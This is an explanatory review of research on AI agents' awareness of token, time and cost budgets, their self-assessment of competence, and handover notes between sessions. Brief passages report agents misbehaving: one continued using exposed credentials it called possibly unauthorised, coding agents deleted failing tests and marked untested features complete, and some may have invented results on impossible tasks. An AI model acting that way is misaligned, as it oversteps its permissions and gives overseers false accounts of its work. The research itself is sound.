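Cognition also noticed that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. Yet Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a documentation page from October 2025, shows that Sonnet 4.5 received a running count. The model's input included the size of the window at the start of a conversation, and after each tool call Anthropic's system added an update, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Anthropic had also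 trained the model to use this information to keep working until the very end of a task.

If Devin's model received the same updates, Cognition's trick changed the number they reported. After 150,000 tokens, a model with the standard window would read that it had 50,000 left. With the larger window, it would read that it had 850,000 left, although Cognition's own limit still left it only 50,000. The agent worked better with the larger window, even though this description of its remaining budget would have been less accurate.

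This suggests that the model did take account of the written number but started finishing up too soon in response. The wrong estimates are harder to explain because Cognition doesn't report which count was in the model's input when it made them. The updates came only after tool calls, so the latest one could have been out of date. Or the model may have misread the count or replaced it with its own guess.

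Engineers at Anthropic saw the same habit when running models on long coding tasks. Compaction wasn't enough to stop it in Sonnet 4.5, so they used context resets. The habit was largely gone in Opus 4.5, the next model they tried, and they dropped the resets.

Opus 4.5 may have stopped wrapping up early because of its training, because it had no countdown to trigger the habit, or both. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the live count. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. With most of its newer models, no count appears by default, but developers can switch on a task budget.

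### Teaching a model to use the number

If the difficulty is in how a model responds to a budget, training could help. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. The agents wrote code to carry out everyday tasks in a set of simulated apps, with a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls. At every turn, the input included the total budget and how much was left.

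Without further training, this information helped the models little. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model successfully finished 37% of tasks within the budget, and the smaller one finished 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs.

Lamb and colleagues then trained some agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a score. An agent scored only on success got better at the tasks but spent about the same amount whatever its budget. Agents that lost points for overspending adapted to their budget, making about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had 10 steps and only 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The agent scored only on success made about one call per step at any budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. The better versions also coped with budgets not used in training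 and with tasks from a different benchmark.

The training gave the agents a general habit of acting on the number of steps remaining, but they still needed that number in writing.

The penalty for going over budget also matters. One version gave any over-budget run a score of −1, even if the agent had completed the task. It generally stayed within budget most reliably, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method's. A milder version, which gave over-budget runs a score of zero, was only 3.3 points below. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty may make an agent hesitant near the limit. This looks rather like Sonnet 4.5's habit, which could have arisen the same way, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

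These results don't necessarily conflict with the success of the Budget Tracker, which involved no training. Liu and colleagues used much larger models and prompted them with explicit instructions for each budget level.

### Do agents know what time it is?

Time is harder for a model to judge than tokens, because its input doesn't show how much time has passed unless something adds that information. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model can learn from its training data how long tasks take people, and can receive a timestamp, but has no access to its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on one chip and 20 on another. Across 68 short tasks, GPT-5's advance estimates were typically about six times too long. In longer tasks with tools, an older model, GPT-4o, reported that ten minutes of work had taken 30 seconds.

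A countdown can help here too. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. When they told the agents the time limit only at the start, a chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When each message also stated the seconds remaining, the rate rose to 32%. The model was able to negotiate, since it reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns.

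Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a line that gave no number but told the agents that the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency, and this produced more deals than the countdown had. Part of a countdown's effect may therefore come from prompting the agent to behave differently, rather than from the information it carries. The countdown's effect also varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 went from 45% to 72% with the countdown, while a small Qwen model with its reasoning switched off stayed at about 31%.

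Agents can also overlook the time that passes between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested how well 18 models decide whether to call a tool again later in a conversation. The models often relied on information that was probably out of date, or fetched information again when they didn't need to. In the retailer's case, an agent working on Tuesday could wrongly trust Monday's tool result about who was using the old server.

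*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), the most thorough test of recent models, gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time at any point. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times, and Fable less than twice as long. Most of the gap between Astra and Fable remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's usual scaffold.

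Every agent had access to a clock, so a lack of information doesn't explain these differences. An agent has to check the clock at a useful moment and then act on what it reads. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and it answered after fifteen minutes.

An agent that finishes on time also may not have used the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 49 of Astra's runs that finished on time on tasks involving tools. In 11, the agent was still doing work that mattered to the result near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful, and in the other 14, it appeared to have finished and ran a command to sleep until the time was up. On nearly two-thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

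Agents were better at judging how long a finished run had taken, but much of this ability came from reading timestamps and other clues in their transcripts. With these clues, Sol's estimates were typically off by only 7%. After the researchers removed them, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of more than five, and the other two models were off by a factor of about 2.6.

### Knowing how much is left to do

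To pace itself, an agent also has to know how much the rest of the job will cost. If it has a budget *B* and has spent *C*, the scaffold can report the remainder, *B* − *C*, exactly. The agent can finish only if that remainder is at least *R*, the cost of the remaining work, and it has to estimate *R*. On Wednesday, the scaffold reports that the retailer's agent has $30 left. The agent expects the invoices to cost $25, but that figure is a forecast of its own performance.

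In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make this forecast. They first recorded complete runs without a budget. Then they showed each model its own run up to a given step and what it had used so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would use or to say that the task couldn't be finished within the budget. They did this with five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, researching on the web, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

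In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, with 60% of the budget used, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. How well a model performed the tasks was only weakly related to how accurate its estimates were.

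Forecasts of time err in the other direction. Before starting work, the three agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study overestimated how long between 63% and 83% of tasks would take. The two studies measured different resources and collected forecasts at different moments, so both results can be right. But because the errors run in opposite directions, a developer probably couldn't correct an agent's forecasts with one general sentence, such as "your jobs usually use more resources than you expect".

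Even poor forecasts can be useful if the scaffold acts on them. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending a run the first time the model called the task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models recognise failure late, but the savings are probably still large because the rule needs only one early "impossible", even if the model goes back to predicting success at the next step.

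Training improved some of these judgements. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, correctly judged whether the puzzle was still solvable about 25% of the time at first, and about 90% of the time after practising on worked examples. It remained much weaker at estimating the amount it would need, and even after further reinforcement learning, only 47% of its ranges contained the true amount. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models from the puzzle to web research, or the other way round, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their scores. An agent that has learned how much of its budget one kind of task will use may still know very little about how much another will use.

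## Does telling an agent its weaknesses change what it attempts?

An agent's competence can't be read off directly like its remaining budget, so someone has to estimate it from past attempts. Suppose the furniture retailer tests its migration agent on a few hundred old tables and adds the results to the system prompt: "You copy table structures correctly 97% of the time. You catch garbled accents in customers' names 40% of the time." An agent that acted on this would copy the structures itself and ask somebody to check the names. In the experiments most similar to this case, models given only their scores hardly changed what they attempted, and they did somewhat better when the prompt also told them what to do with the scores.

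### Monitoring and control

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about as often as it expects to, so that about 80% of the jobs it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. Calibration isn't enough for choosing between jobs. An agent that gets 60% of tables right and gives every table a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which tables to hand over. It also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to jobs that will succeed than to jobs that will fail. Researchers score discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

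In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided thinking into an object level, which does a task, and a meta-level, which oversees it. The meta-level receives information about the task through monitoring and adjusts the object level through control. A student is monitoring when she senses that she hasn't learned a list of words, and exercising control when she keeps studying because of it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for assessing AI by human cognitive abilities, classifies calibration and noticing errors as monitoring, and correcting errors as control.

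*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) explains that monitoring and control can each occur without the other. An agent that asks a person to check every table, good or bad, has control without monitoring. As an example of monitoring without control, *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

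An agent that is given a written account of its weaknesses has less monitoring to do, because a developer has already measured how often it succeeds. The agent still has to believe the figures and act on them.

### Agents expect to succeed

Models that haven't been told their weaknesses are usually too optimistic about what they can do. In the simplest of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, then separately had it try them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

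Another of the experiments used 499 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the researchers asked the model for a fresh estimate of its chances. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, though the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the model got to know the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose even on problems they went on to fail, though more slowly than on those they went on to solve. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

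Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger gaps on harder problems. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes across several files. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each finished repair and estimated the chance it was correct. In one version, they instructed the second agent to look for bugs first.

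| Model | Actual success | Predicted after an ordinary review | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

These are a model's judgements of work by another copy of itself, so they aren't quite self-assessments, but they resemble how a company might have an agent check its own output.

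The instruction to look for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for good repairs as for bad ones, so the model became less optimistic without getting better at spotting its failures. The other two models' estimates fell further on the bad repairs, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. A note such as "you tend to be overconfident" could easily have the same effect as the instruction had on GPT-5.2-Codex, correcting the agent's average estimate without helping it decide which jobs to refuse.

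Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates partway through each run. Unlike Sonnet, Opus 4.5 became less confident as it worked. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way in to 17% at three quarters, which is below its real success rate. But its doubt was about as strong in successful runs as in failed ones, so the retailer couldn't have used it to decide which runs to stop.

### MIRROR's four conditions

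If agents misjudge their abilities, a developer can measure those abilities and write them down. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models from eight companies.

Wang first used questions from a bank of 5,000 to profile each model's accuracy on eight skills, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. A skill counted as weak if the model's accuracy on it was below that model's own median, so every model had weak skills, however good it was overall.

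The main test, Experiment 9, used 597 tasks, each with two parts that called on different skills. All the models received the same 297 tasks, and Wang tailored the other 300 to particular models' strengths and weaknesses. For each part, a model could answer by itself, use a tool or pass the question on. Wang ran the tasks in three formats. In one, the model worked freely with tools. In another, it made a decision at a checkpoint. In the third, it had no tools, and Wang looked for signs of caution such as hedging.

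The tasks were the same in all four conditions. The main measure, the confident failure rate, is the share of task parts requiring a weak skill that the model answered by itself and got wrong.

| Condition | What changed | Confident failure rate | Parts the model answered by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | The model received only the task | 0.600 | 89.8% |
| Scores | The prompt also contained the model's own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% |
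| Scores and instruction | The prompt also told the model how to act on the scores | 0.514 | 76.5% |
| Router | An outside program used the scores to decide which parts to pass on | 0.143 | 45.7% |

The failure rates are averages over all 16 models, and the last column covers 11 of them.

Wang concludes that models have some knowledge of their limits but don't act on it, and that the remedy is an external constraint. The table doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that only such a constraint is effective. Adding the scores made no detectable difference to the failure rate, but adding an instruction lowered it by nine percentage points (p = 0.0004), even though nothing forced the model to comply. The same facts therefore had almost no effect as a description, helped somewhat as an instruction, and appear to have helped a great deal when enforced.

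### How much did the router help?

The router's success is partly due to how the measure is defined. A part that the model passes on can't count as a confident failure, even if whoever receives it gets it wrong. The router passes on the parts that need a weak skill, and those are the only parts that the measure counts. A router that always did this would bring the rate to zero for any model, as happened in one of Wang's supplementary analyses. Wang also compared the router with methods that passed on the same amount of work but chose it by the model's confidence in each answer. These left the rate at about 30%, but some of the parts they passed on needed strong skills, and catching mistakes in those parts doesn't lower the rate.

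The figures for 11 models allow a rough check on how well the models or router chose which parts to pass on. With no information, the models answered 89.8% of all parts themselves and got 32.4% of all parts right. With their scores in the prompt, these figures fell to 84.7% and 31.0%, so the models passed on another 5.1% of all parts and lost correct answers on 1.4%. If their other answers stayed the same, they would have correctly answered about 27% of those additional parts, compared with 36% of everything they attempted with no information. The same calculation gives 27% for scores with an instruction and 26% for the router.

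By this estimate, the models chose which parts to give up about as well as the router did, but they gave up far fewer. Even bare scores seem to have improved the models' choices slightly, though not enough to show in the failure rate.

A fairer test of the router also counts whether the parts it passes on are answered correctly. Wang found that people and tools correctly answered only 50.2% of 540 parts passed to them. At that accuracy, the router raised the overall share of parts answered correctly from 37.3% to 47.5%. If the helpers were right 80% of the time, the share would be 62.3%.

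In this analysis the router passes about half the parts to helpers, and Wang's figures imply that the models would have answered only about 30% of those correctly. Helpers who are wrong half the time therefore still improve the result, as would any helper who gets more than 30% right. The gain comes from giving difficult questions to helpers who are better at them, and the retailer would have to pay them for half of the work. The analysis doesn't show whether the model could have made the same choices with a better prompt.

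Missing data further weakens the results but doesn't reverse them. Requests to the models failed for 28% of the parts in this experiment. Under the router, the failure rate fell from 0.71 to 0.35 when Wang counted every missing answer as wrong, and from 0.65 to 0.19 with missing answers excluded.

Wang also tested twenty people, who had a confident failure rate of zero. This is weak evidence that people know their limits better than models do, because the participants answered nearly all the questions in the first experiment correctly and so had hardly any weaknesses to take into account.

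Fifteen of the 16 models in Wang's experiment have open weights, and several date from 2024. The other, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also well behind current models and had one of the worst failure rates, at 0.937 with no information. The experiment is good evidence that a list of scores can fail to change behaviour. The evidence for newer models comes from studies with different designs.

### A score doesn't say what to do

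There is also a simple reason why bare scores might have little effect. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of being right. A mistake costs *M*, and asking a person costs *A*. The expected cost of going ahead is (1 − *p*)*M*, so the agent should ask when (1 − *p*)*M* is greater than *A*, which means when

*p* < 1 − *A*/*M*.

If a mistake is twice as bad as asking for help, the agent should go ahead whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake is 20 times as bad, it needs to be 95% sure. An agent that gets 90% of customers' names right should therefore go ahead with a mailing list and perhaps ask for help with legal notices. It can't decide either case just from being told "you get 90% of names right", because it also needs to know how bad a mistake would be.

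As Wang describes it, the scores condition supplied *p* but no information about *A* or *M*. A model that was told it was 45% accurate at spatial questions and still attempted them may have taken the score into account but treated a wrong answer as mattering little. The instruction would have helped by supplying the missing information.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, varied these ingredients separately. They used records of human decisions, such as which loan applications a lender approved and which hotel guests cancelled. A model predicted the outcome of each case, then decided whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind.

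When the prompt didn't say how bad a wrong answer was compared with asking, models applied very different standards. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the stated accuracy was above about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, held back until about 91%. Without that comparison, neither threshold can be called wrong. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as asking, which makes 75% the correct threshold. They also tested the models with more reasoning before the decision.

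| Prompt and settings | GPT-5-mini, correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy and cost | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| Accuracy, with more reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Accuracy and cost, with more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

The cost sentence barely helped the smaller Qwen model until the model could reason about it. Fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation helped more than any prompt. The prompt gave the statistical rule's accuracy rather than the model's own track record, so the experiment tests whether models can use a stated accuracy, not whether they accept a description of themselves. With that reservation, the result agrees with MIRROR in that models did better when the text explained more of what followed from the number.

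### Asking for help too often

The models in MIRROR attempted too much. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error. Seven open-weight models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could either answer each one or consult an expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for consulting. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert.

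The highest penalty for consulting the expert was at least 1.5 points, so a model that asked would end up with −0.5 points or less even if the expert was right, whereas a wrong answer of its own would leave it with zero. The models still consulted the expert on between 21% and 94% of questions. Four of the seven asked more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points, when a small penalty was introduced. Five asked more often when told that the expert replies after zero seconds, with no penalty. Mentioning the wait seems to have made the option more prominent. Text about an agent's options can affect its choices in ways that have little to do with what the text means.

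The seven models ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, which probably made their results worse. But You and colleagues also tried a simpler version on 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Sixteen clearly asked on more than half of the questions when asking was certain to lose points. The researchers couldn't establish that another 18 did so on even 5%.

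To find out where the decision goes wrong, You and colleagues removed the questions and left only the numbers. They told each of the original seven models its own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the price, and asked which action had the higher expected score. The models chose correctly 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, while always choosing the same action would have been correct 50% of the time. All seven could pick the larger of two numbers almost perfectly, and when the prompt gave both expected scores instead of the three facts, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. The models mostly had trouble working out the expected scores from the three facts.

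This suggests putting the conclusion in the prompt and leaving out the facts. Instead of "you catch 40% of garbled accents", the retailer could write "send every table that contains names to a person for checking". But this has drawbacks too. When You and colleagues gave three models a table of expected scores alongside real science questions, the models' accuracy in answering the questions fell by 6 to 36 percentage points with the original wording. Unrelated text of the same length did much less damage. The researchers don't explain the effect, but it shows that an accurate self-description can make an agent worse at the job it describes.

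An outside rule avoids this, because the numbers never enter the prompt. In another experiment, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions or passed them to a stronger model. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only whose answer was used. A rule that compared expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. This is better evidence for enforcement than MIRROR's failure rate, since the scoring deducted points for every consultation and gave no credit when the stronger model was wrong.

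The rule did as well with one overall accuracy figure for each model as it did with the model's confidence on each question. A short written fact was therefore enough, provided that a program applied it.

### Current agents on impossible tasks

Answering questions is very different from running commands for hours, as an agent may do. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Salesforce tested GPT-5.5 on this kind of agent work. They took feasible tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works at a command line, and made versions with a hidden or visible obstacle. In one version, the agent is told to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. It should notice this, stop, and file a report that gives the right reason.

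The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks (84.4%) but did everything required in only 26 (40.6%). In some of the other runs it may have invented a result, carried on, or stopped without the proper report, so not all of the gap is a failure to act on what it knew. Still, when an agent built on a 2026 model recognises an obstacle and doesn't stop for it, that is a fairly clear case of monitoring without control.

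The researchers then kept the model unchanged and had another program search for a better scaffold by rewriting prompts, checks and stopping rules. On the tasks used in the search, the share of fully correct stops rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. But in a parallel experiment on customer service for a shop, a scaffold selected in the same way did no better than the original on new impossible requests, at 25.0%. It also cut the share of *possible* requests that the agent completed from 59.4% to 28.1%. A second search that also rewarded completing possible requests left that share at 59.4%. A developer who writes only about an agent's weaknesses might cause the same damage, because such a note leaves out what the agent does well.

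In one variant, the scaffold could write the report itself when it detected an obstacle. This produced 53 correct reports out of 64, none of them written by the agent. The retailer benefits from a correct stop whether the scaffold or the agent reports it, but these reports don't measure the agent's self-knowledge unless the scaffold is treated as part of the agent.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar lean towards action in every one of 17 models except Claude Opus 4.7. It used 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. The models were right in 80.6% of the cases that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%.

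Both studies are about whether a task is possible, rather than whether a particular agent is good at it. Neither repeats MIRROR's comparison by putting a model's own scores in the prompt. Still, their results make it unlikely that better models have closed the gap between noticing and acting.

### Is the problem belief or control?

Barkan and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang's. In their remaining experiment, a model played a software contractor. It received nine coding job offers in a row, and each job it accepted earned it $1 if the code worked and lost it $1 if the code didn't. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Everything stayed in its context window, including its earlier code and whether that code had worked.

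The researchers built 512 such sequences from 271 tasks that all the models could solve and 193 that none could, so that each offer had a 50% chance of being worth accepting. Accepting every offer or declining every offer would earn nothing on average. An agent that could perfectly predict which tasks it would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most of the early offers but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. It hadn't become better at telling good offers from bad ones, but its estimates had been slightly informative from the start. Once it stopped accepting nearly everything, it could use that information, and the offers it declined were more often the bad ones. GPT-4.1 saw the same kind of record but stayed overconfident and earned roughly nothing. No model fully overcame its overconfidence,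 even after failing half of the tasks in its history.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions fitted the stated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a cut-off above which the model accepted offers and below which it declined them. These cut-offs explained nearly all of every model's decisions and fitted a consistent dislike of risk. The models chose sensibly given what they believed about their chances, but those beliefs were wrong.

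So Wang locates the fault in control, while Barkan and colleagues locate it in belief. The two experiments made different parts of the task easy, which explains much of this disagreement. In the contractor game, control was easy. The stakes were equal and explicit, so the model needed only to compare its estimate with a figure somewhat above 50%, and it wrote the estimate immediately before the decision, on the same line. The remaining source of error was belief. MIRROR supplied the belief, as a list of scores, and left the model to work out what followed from it.

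When a model writes its estimate and decision together, the match between them is also weaker evidence that the estimate drove the decision. The model may write "yes" after "80%" because the two go together in text, even if something else would have driven its choice had nobody asked for a number. Other evidence does suggest that models' confidence affects what they do, at least when they face a single question with a clear option to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used interventions on models' internal activity to show that signals related to confidence influence whether a model declines to answer.

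Telling an agent its weaknesses seems to have less effect once the agent has to act in several steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decoded an agent's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity as it reasoned towards a choice. When these beliefs became more accurate, the chosen action rarely changed at the same time. Changing the reasoning text strongly affected the choice, even when the researchers only inserted a single suggested action. This fits the difference MIRROR found between scores and instructions. A sentence that names an action affects the agent's behaviour more directly than one that corrects a belief.

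The contractor game isn't a clean counterexample to this, since its prompt also told the models to keep past failures in mind and to treat them as a sign of overconfidence. Sonnet 3.5 responded to a record of its own failures together with advice on how to read it, which makes the set-up closer to MIRROR's scores with an instruction than to its scores alone. The record was also more vivid than a table of percentages, because the failed code was still visible. Nobody has separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the more vivid record.

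*STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage stock over a long period, separates mistakes in understanding the situation from mistakes in responding to it, because the two need different remedies. If the retailer's agent wrongly believes that it catches most garbled accents, an accurate note addresses the fault. If it already knows that it doesn't and carries on regardless, a second note is unlikely to help, and the retailer needs a rule or a lock.

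A developer can also have the model estimate its chances of success and let a separate program decide how to act on the estimate. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a scaffold that asks the model, before it starts a problem, how likely it is to solve it, and feeds the answer into a control rule fitted to that model. This suits a model that makes informative estimates but doesn't act on them. It would do little for Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

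### Tasks that need two skills

A note about weaknesses usually lists skills one at a time, but real jobs combine them. When the retailer's agent copies the invoices, it has to get the table structure right and catch the garbled names. If it does the first 80% of the time and the second 70% of the time, its chance of doing both also depends on how often the two failures happen together. That chance is 50% if they never do, 56% if they are independent, and 70% if they overlap as much as possible.

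MIRROR includes a test of whether models can predict their success on such combinations. The larger version has 112 tasks, four for each of the 28 possible pairs of skills. The model rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it would answer the combined task correctly. Wang measured the gap between that confidence and the actual result, then subtracted the equivalent gap for the main skill alone. A score of zero would mean that the model was no worse at predicting its success on combined tasks than on single ones.

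The scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.758 across the models. Every model had an average confidence above 73% but got fewer than 54% of the combined tasks right. The average score was 0.73 for tasks that combined language with social understanding, and 0.22 for tasks that combined social understanding with following procedures. A general warning that combined tasks are harder would therefore be too strong for some combinations and too weak for others.

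The models made these predictions without seeing their scores for the separate skills. A model that had "80%" and "70%" in its prompt could at least have worked out that its chance of managing both was no higher than 70%, and several models in this test were more confident than their lower score would justify. But Wang didn't test models with their scores in the prompt, and You and colleagues' models had trouble comparing three numbers, so there is some reason to doubt that every model would work out this limit. For the invoices, the retailer would do better to record how often the agent copies whole invoices correctly, though it would then have one more number to measure for every combination of skills that matters.

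## Can an agent write adequate notes for its later self?

A developer can measure how well the furniture retailer's agent copies tables and put the result in its prompt. But only the agent has a full account of what happened on Monday, so it has to write the handover notes that Tuesday's session will rely on for that history. Agents left to decide how to write such notes have often written poor ones. Their notes have improved, with much of the improvement coming from scaffolds that leave less to the agent's judgement and some from better models.

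### What the writer has to guess

By Monday evening the agent's context window might contain 150,000 tokens of commands, results and messages, which it has to reduce to a page. Let *p* be the chance that a later session will need a particular fact, *V* the damage if the fact is missing, and *c* the cost of loading it into every later session. The fact is worth writing down if

*pV* > *c*.

The agent can estimate *c* from the length of the line, but *p* and *V* depend on things that haven't happened yet. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's memory experiments, describes some notes as predictions for this reason. Writing everything down causes other problems. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), another report on the same experiments, explains that loading too many notes at the start of a session uses up tokens and makes the model follow instructions less well.

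*V* is small for the number of tables copied, because Tuesday's session can count them again. It is large for the promise to the accountant, but on Monday evening the agent may see that promise as one polite message among hundreds.

The agent also writes while all of Monday's material is still in its input, so it may not notice when a note depends on that material. "Fixed the accents the same way as before" is useful only to a reader who can see the earlier fix. People who write handovers make the same mistake, but a colleague can call them the next day. Tuesday's session can't ask Monday's, and it may have no reason to, since a file that leaves out the promise looks as complete as one that includes it.

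### An initialiser, a list and a log

The best-known method for handing work from one session to the next comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). Anthropic's engineers asked Opus 4.5 to build a working copy of the claude.ai website over many context windows, starting from a one-line request. Even with compaction, the agent fell short of a production-quality site, and it tended to fail in one of two ways.

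Early in a project, the agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context partway through, and left the next session with a half-built, undocumented feature. That session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic site working again. Later in a project, a new session would see that much already worked and declare the whole job finished. A third-party summary, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that agents marked features as complete without testing them from end to end, for instance after testing small pieces of code while the page itself was broken.

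Anthropic's solution gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. In that session, an initialising agent prepares the project. Each later session is supposed to complete one feature.

| Part | What it contains | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | More than 200 requirements with steps for testing each, all marked as failing at the start | Building everything at once; declaring the project finished too soon |
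| One feature per session | An instruction to make limited progress and leave the code in working order | Running out of context with a feature half built |
| Progress file | A running log of what each session did | The next session guessing what happened |
| Version history | A saved copy of the code after each piece of work, with a short description | An incomplete or wrong log; changes that broke something |
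| Start-up script | Commands that start the site and run basic tests | Building on top of a fault left by the previous session |

Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, adds that the prompt forbids the agent from deleting or editing tests, because agents often made failing tests "pass" by removing them.

The feature list helps with the writer's guessing problem because the initialiser writes it before the work begins. A later session doesn't have to decide what "finished" means after seeing how much is already there. Every item starts marked as failing, so a session that forgets to update one will probably cause some repeated work. In a plain log, omitting an unfinished feature could lead the next session to skip it.

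The retailer's initialiser could write 112 entries, one per table, each requiring matching row counts and a check of accented names. On Tuesday morning the agent would find 68 entries marked as passing and 44 as failing. That is more useful than "71 tables copied", which could lead a reader to overlook the three copied tables that nobody has checked.

But the promise to the accountant can only go in the free text of the progress file. It doesn't belong in this list because it isn't a feature, no test covers it, and the initialiser couldn't have foreseen it. The version history wouldn't contain it either, since making a promise changes no code. What goes in the free text still depends on the agent's judgement about what matters. The method works best for facts that somebody can list beforehand or a program can check.

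### Cognition relies on the model's own notes

Cognition tested that judgement more directly while adapting Devin to Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote notes in files such as SUMMARY.md without being asked, and wrote more as its context window filled. This meant Cognition might be able to remove some of its own memory-management software and rely on the model's notes instead.

When Cognition relied on the model's notes alone, performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and the agent later lacked specific knowledge. According to Cognition, the model couldn't recognise what it didn't know or predict which facts would matter later. In some cases the agent spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

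Cognition published no figures for this trial and expected better prompts to improve the notes. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. The result is still informative because Cognition compared the notes with another written summary, which its own system produced. The problem was therefore what the notes contained or how the agent used them, rather than carrying text forward in general.

Paraphrasing the task is an odd mistake, because the agent has the original wording and copying it takes no judgement. Suppose the head of IT asked the retailer's agent to "move every table except those marked archived, and keep the column names". On Monday evening the agent might shorten this to "migrate the customer database", which is accurate but omits both conditions. On Tuesday the agent could follow its notes faithfully and still copy the archived tables and rename columns. A scaffold can prevent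 this by inserting the original request, word for word, into every session.

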